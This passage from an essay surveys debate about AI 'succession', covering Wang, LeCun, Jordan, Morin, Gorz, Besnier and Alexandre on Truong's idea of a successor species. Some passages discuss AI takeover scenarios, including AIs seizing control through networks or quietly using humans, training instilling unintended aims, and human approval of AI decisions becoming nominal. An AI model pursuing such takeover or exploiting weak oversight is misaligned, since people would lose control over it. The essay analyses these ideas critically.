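The Riemann proof set off a public argument about succession. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that he could hardly imagine people controlling one a thousand times smarter than themselves. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Wang accused colleagues of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely, in a passage that IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) quotes at greater length. He disagrees with Sutton about whether succession is inevitable and with Truong about its value.

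Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted the premise. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports his remark that an AI that still can't drive would be "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, he argues that current systems fail at physical tasks a child picks up naturally, and that language models alone won't lead to general intelligence. He favours world models, which learn how their surroundings behave and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

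Driving is an awkward example, since driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in several American cities for years, although they use software built for the purpose. The wider point is evidence against a Successor that manages without people, because somebody has to repair the power stations. It is much weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, since an economy could stop needing accountants long before it stopped needing plumbers. LeCun also objects to the current method of building AI, not to the goal, and if world models work as he hopes, they will supply the missing skill.

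Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the word "superintelligence". In an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), he calls it "a science-fiction term" and says that such talk does harm when it dominates public debate. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. Kulveit and colleagues do too, and their argument doesn't need the term.

Wang's position has its own difficulty because Meta is building the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked in August why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build that future. Hendrycks would answer that they fear a rival will build it first. Wang seems to see this problem, since he wants the whole industry to change course. Giella reports that he cites Zuckerberg's call for every lab, including Meta, to spend the vast majority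 of its computing power on customers instead of on AI that improves itself. But if a lab kept a tenth of its computing power for self-improving AI and its total doubled every year, that tenth would exceed today's total in under four years.

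## How French-language writers received and disputed the idea

Published responses that name Truong are hard to find. His clearest success was a novel, *Le Successeur de pierre*, which, according to Author Wars, won the French-language novel category of the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a leading French award for science fiction and fantasy. In 2012 Gallimard reissued it in Folio Science-fiction, a paperback series that also includes Isaac Asimov and Philip K. Dick, for less than half the price of the first edition. But a jury can admire a novel without believing in the future it describes, and neither the prize nor the reissue shows what readers thought of the claim in *Totalement inhumaine*.

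Tony Thorström of Uppsala University published an article on the novel in the Grenoble journal Iris in 2017, among papers on the contemporary body and identity. Thorström interprets it through three theorists who doubt that a self is complete before it uses tools. The psychoanalyst Félix Guattari held that institutions, media and machines help produce a person's subjectivity. Mark B. N. Hansen, a media theorist, argues that digital technology changes how we perceive and move, but still works through a living body. Brian Rotman, who trained as a mathematician, suggests that writing helped people imagine a mind without a body, because they can read the word "I" on a page when nobody is there to say it.

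This approach suits the novel, but it blurs the idea of succession. If people and their technologies have always shaped one another, there is no purely human era that ends when a machine era begins. But a gradual change can still end something. Latin became French in Gaul without any one generation switching languages, and nobody grows up speaking Latin now.

In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) gives the essay itself one sentence. He treats it as an example of the wish to leave matter behind, and connects it with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought evolution was leading minds towards a final union in God. Besnier reads Truong as arguing that human evolution gradually sheds the weight of the body until, perhaps at the Last Judgement, consciousness abandons the body like a cumbersome boat.

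The boat resembles Truong's own image of humanity as a *habitacle*, a compartment in which consciousness travels, but the two accounts differ over who the passengers are. Besnier describes human beings evolving and changing boats. In Truong's definition, which Lambert quotes, a new form of life takes over, and the human passengers may not survive. Besnier's version brings Truong close to Moravec and Kurzweil, who hope to move human minds into computers, and readers could look forward to it as their own future. Truong's definition includes no such future for anyone now alive. His title also counts against Besnier's reading, since a human being who had only shed a body would hardly be "totally inhuman".

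### Morin and Gorz on minds without bodies

In *L'Identité humaine*, published in 2001, the same year as Truong's essay, the sociologist Edgar Morin imagines how networked artificial intelligences might supplant human minds. He credits the American computer scientist Bill Joy with the idea that humanity could disappear to make room for them, and doesn't mention Truong in that passage.

Morin argued that life was autonomous from the beginning, while machines began as instruments that depended on people for everything. Machines have become more autonomous because people wanted to save themselves work. In 2001 they still couldn't reproduce, regenerate or free themselves from humans, but Morin thought they might if AI and self-organising machines developed together.

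Morin first described a good outcome, in which machines would take over the drudgery, computers would become partners in debate, and people could turn to the essential questions of their destiny. In the opposite outcome, artificial intelligences would form societies, divide work among themselves and take control of the world through the artificial nervous system that began with the internet. Truong's forecast resembles this second outcome, but Morin offered it only as a hypothesis and expressed no hope in it.

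Morin also considers a less extreme possibility, in which the dominant intelligences lack certain human qualities and use us to supply them without our suspecting it. This bears on the weakest point of Truong's mechanism, its reliance on human help. People might go on repairing power stations and reviewing code for a system they no longer directed, much as bees go on making honey for a beekeeper. They would have power over the system only if they knew it depended on them and could threaten to stop.

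André Gorz, a philosopher and early theorist of political ecology, argued that people who predicted machines would succeed humanity had misunderstood intelligence. He was criticizing Moravec, Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who called the brain a "meat machine", and did not name Truong.

Gorz starts by distinguishing two French words for knowledge. *Connaissance* is what we can state about an object. *Savoir*, as Gorz uses it, is what we have learned by living in a body, such as how to walk, handle things or read a face. Much of what the railway fitter of the 1980s knew was *savoir*, which is why engineers found it so hard to turn into rules. Gorz holds that judgement grows out of this bodily knowledge and out of feeling. Without needs, fears and desires, a mind could still calculate and remember, but it would have no reason to treat one thing as more important than another.

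Gorz then asks who chooses the problems. The pioneers of AI had shown that machines could solve many problems once someone had defined them precisely. People define problems because they lack something, an experience that begins with a newborn's hunger and thirst. An intelligence freed from the body would lack nothing and therefore have no aims. Gorz calls this "la puissance sans objet" (power without an object), a phrase from the poet Paul Valéry.

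According to Gorz, Moravec ran into the difficulty himself. The bodiless mind he imagined in *Mind Children* ended up as a kind of timeless radiation that converted the universe into thought. Moravec and others then moved towards artificial life, building machines that maintain, repair and reproduce themselves, because an intelligence needs a living body of its own to learn from experience.

That last step brings Gorz closer to Truong than the hostile tone suggests, because the Successor is by definition a form of life. It need not resemble a human mind. Programs on a network compete for memory and electricity, and those that get none disappear. The survivors could behave as if they wanted these things without feeling anything, just as ivy grows towards the light and the Code Red worm spread without having desires.

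Today's AI agents pursue aims although they have never been hungry. Developers reward certain results in training, and the trained system then works towards such results, often by breaking a large task into smaller ones that nobody specified. Gorz could reply that the aims come from the developers and their customers, who do have needs. That fairly describes where the aims start, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training can instil an aim the developers didn't intend. Gorz's argument therefore does little to rule out replacement by machines.

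Gorz's objection has more force against the claim that the Successor will inherit consciousness, which Truong's definition requires. Gorz holds that consciousness is inseparable from a body that has felt need. The programs in Tierra vanished when space ran out, and few people would say that this mattered to them. If Gorz is right, selection might produce something that preserves itself effectively and outlasts us without being conscious. But his evidence comes from living bodies, and it shows that flesh is sufficient for felt need but does not show that it is necessary.

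Gorz also says that it matters little whether the prophecies are feasible, and that they express an alliance of science and capital. In his view, money can buy almost anything and theoretical knowledge can serve almost any purpose, so both can pursue power without deciding what it is for. Capital also profits whenever it replaces something nature provides free with something it can sell. Gorz points to the existing markets in sperm, eggs and surrogate motherhood, and expects markets in "improved" children and then in posthumans. Truong had told a story of this kind fourteen years earlier in *Reproduction interdite*.

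Gorz thought that the alliance between capital and science was beginning to break down, because capital cannot do without science, whereas science equipped with artificial intelligence and artificial life might one day do without capital. So far, science has instead become more dependent on capital. Leading AI research needs chips and data centres on a scale that few institutions apart from large companies can afford, and many researchers have left universities to work for those companies. The alliance still explains well why people build AI, but it doesn't show what the machines will be able to do. Speculators hoping for quick profits financed many of Britain's railways in the 1840s, and their motives did not stop the railways from working.

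### Besnier and Alexandre on what people should want

Besnier discusses the wish for a successor, and says at the outset that the lecture is not a forecast. To explain why anyone would find the end of humanity attractive, Besnier turns to Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1950s of "Promethean shame", the feeling that we no longer measure up to the things we make. Manufacturers can replace a broken product with an identical one, but each person is unique and will die. Anders described a dying man who asked whether he could be preserved like tinned fruit or replaced by a spare man.

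Besnier also compares posthumanists to the Gnostics of the first two centuries of Christianity, who believed that a clumsy or malicious creator had botched the world and hoped that a good god would remake it. Posthumanists likewise hope for a fresh start, one without humanity. Besnier refuses to call them heirs of the Enlightenment because they don't want progress that would improve humanity's chances.

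The Gnostic comparison suits Truong better than the shame does, because his argument would follow from horror at human cruelty but not from shame at being weaker than a machine. According to Besnier, most transhumanists want to end human dominance because they think humanity is feeble, while many ecologists want to end it because they think humanity is harmful. In the last pages of *Totalement inhumaine*, Truong welcomes a machine, as the transhumanists do, but he does so because of what human beings do to one another.

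During the discussion after the lecture, the journalist Ariel Kyrou objected for another reason to grouping ecological thinkers with transhumanists. Kyrou said that the ecological thinkers Besnier had in mind insist on limits and on the body, while transhumanists want to abolish limits and escape the body. Besnier agreed that the two should not be confused, but maintained that both want to be done with humanity as it has been. Truong's essay supports Besnier on this narrower point, since it combines hope in technology with a harsh judgment of humanity.

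None of this shows that the Successor will not come, because people can want something for bad reasons and still get it. Besnier does give a reason to think that something would be missing if it did. Human intelligence, he says, includes the ability to resist our own automatic reactions and to do things that serve no purpose, such as poetry. He also distinguishes signs, which invite a reply, from signals, which merely trigger a reaction, and said in 2023 that chatbots produce only signals. Their behaviour makes that hard to maintain, since a user can ask a chatbot what it meant by a phrase, receive an explanation that fits, and then ask about the explanation. Any remaining difference from a conversation with a person must lie in whether anything inside the machine understands, and Besnier's distinction doesn't provide a way to find out.

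Besnier would rather people accept that they are finite and vulnerable, and refuse to let humanity split into the privileged and the "chimpanzés du futur" (chimpanzees of the future). According to Besnier, Laurent Alexandre says people who fail to keep up with AI will become these chimpanzees. Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, has often debated with Besnier and wrote a book with him in 2016. Besnier complains that Alexandre presents this future as inevitable.

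In an interview about *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance*, a co-written book on AI and the 2027 French presidential election, Alexandre said he expects AI to surpass nearly all humans in 2027. Readers will be able to check that prediction, unlike Truong's "before long". He also expects superintelligence to arrive during the next president's term, and wants the state to dismiss senior officials who don't understand the technology.

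But Alexandre does not want AI to take over. He thinks it could govern better than politicians from a purely rational point of view, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. Like Truong, he describes AI as a form of life, "une espèce intelligente" that could become far superior to humanity, but he draws the opposite conclusion and would forbid it to improve itself without supervision or make decisions without human permission.

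The second rule would be hard to keep. An official who has to approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each. If nearly all of them are sound, the official will soon stop reading closely, and anyone who refuses one will have to justify overruling a system that, by Alexandre's own forecast, is more intelligent than almost everyone. In practice the machine would be deciding, even though the law still required an official's permission. To prevent this, officials would need enough time and independent advice to refuse recommendations, which would slow the adaptation that Alexandre wants France to speed up.
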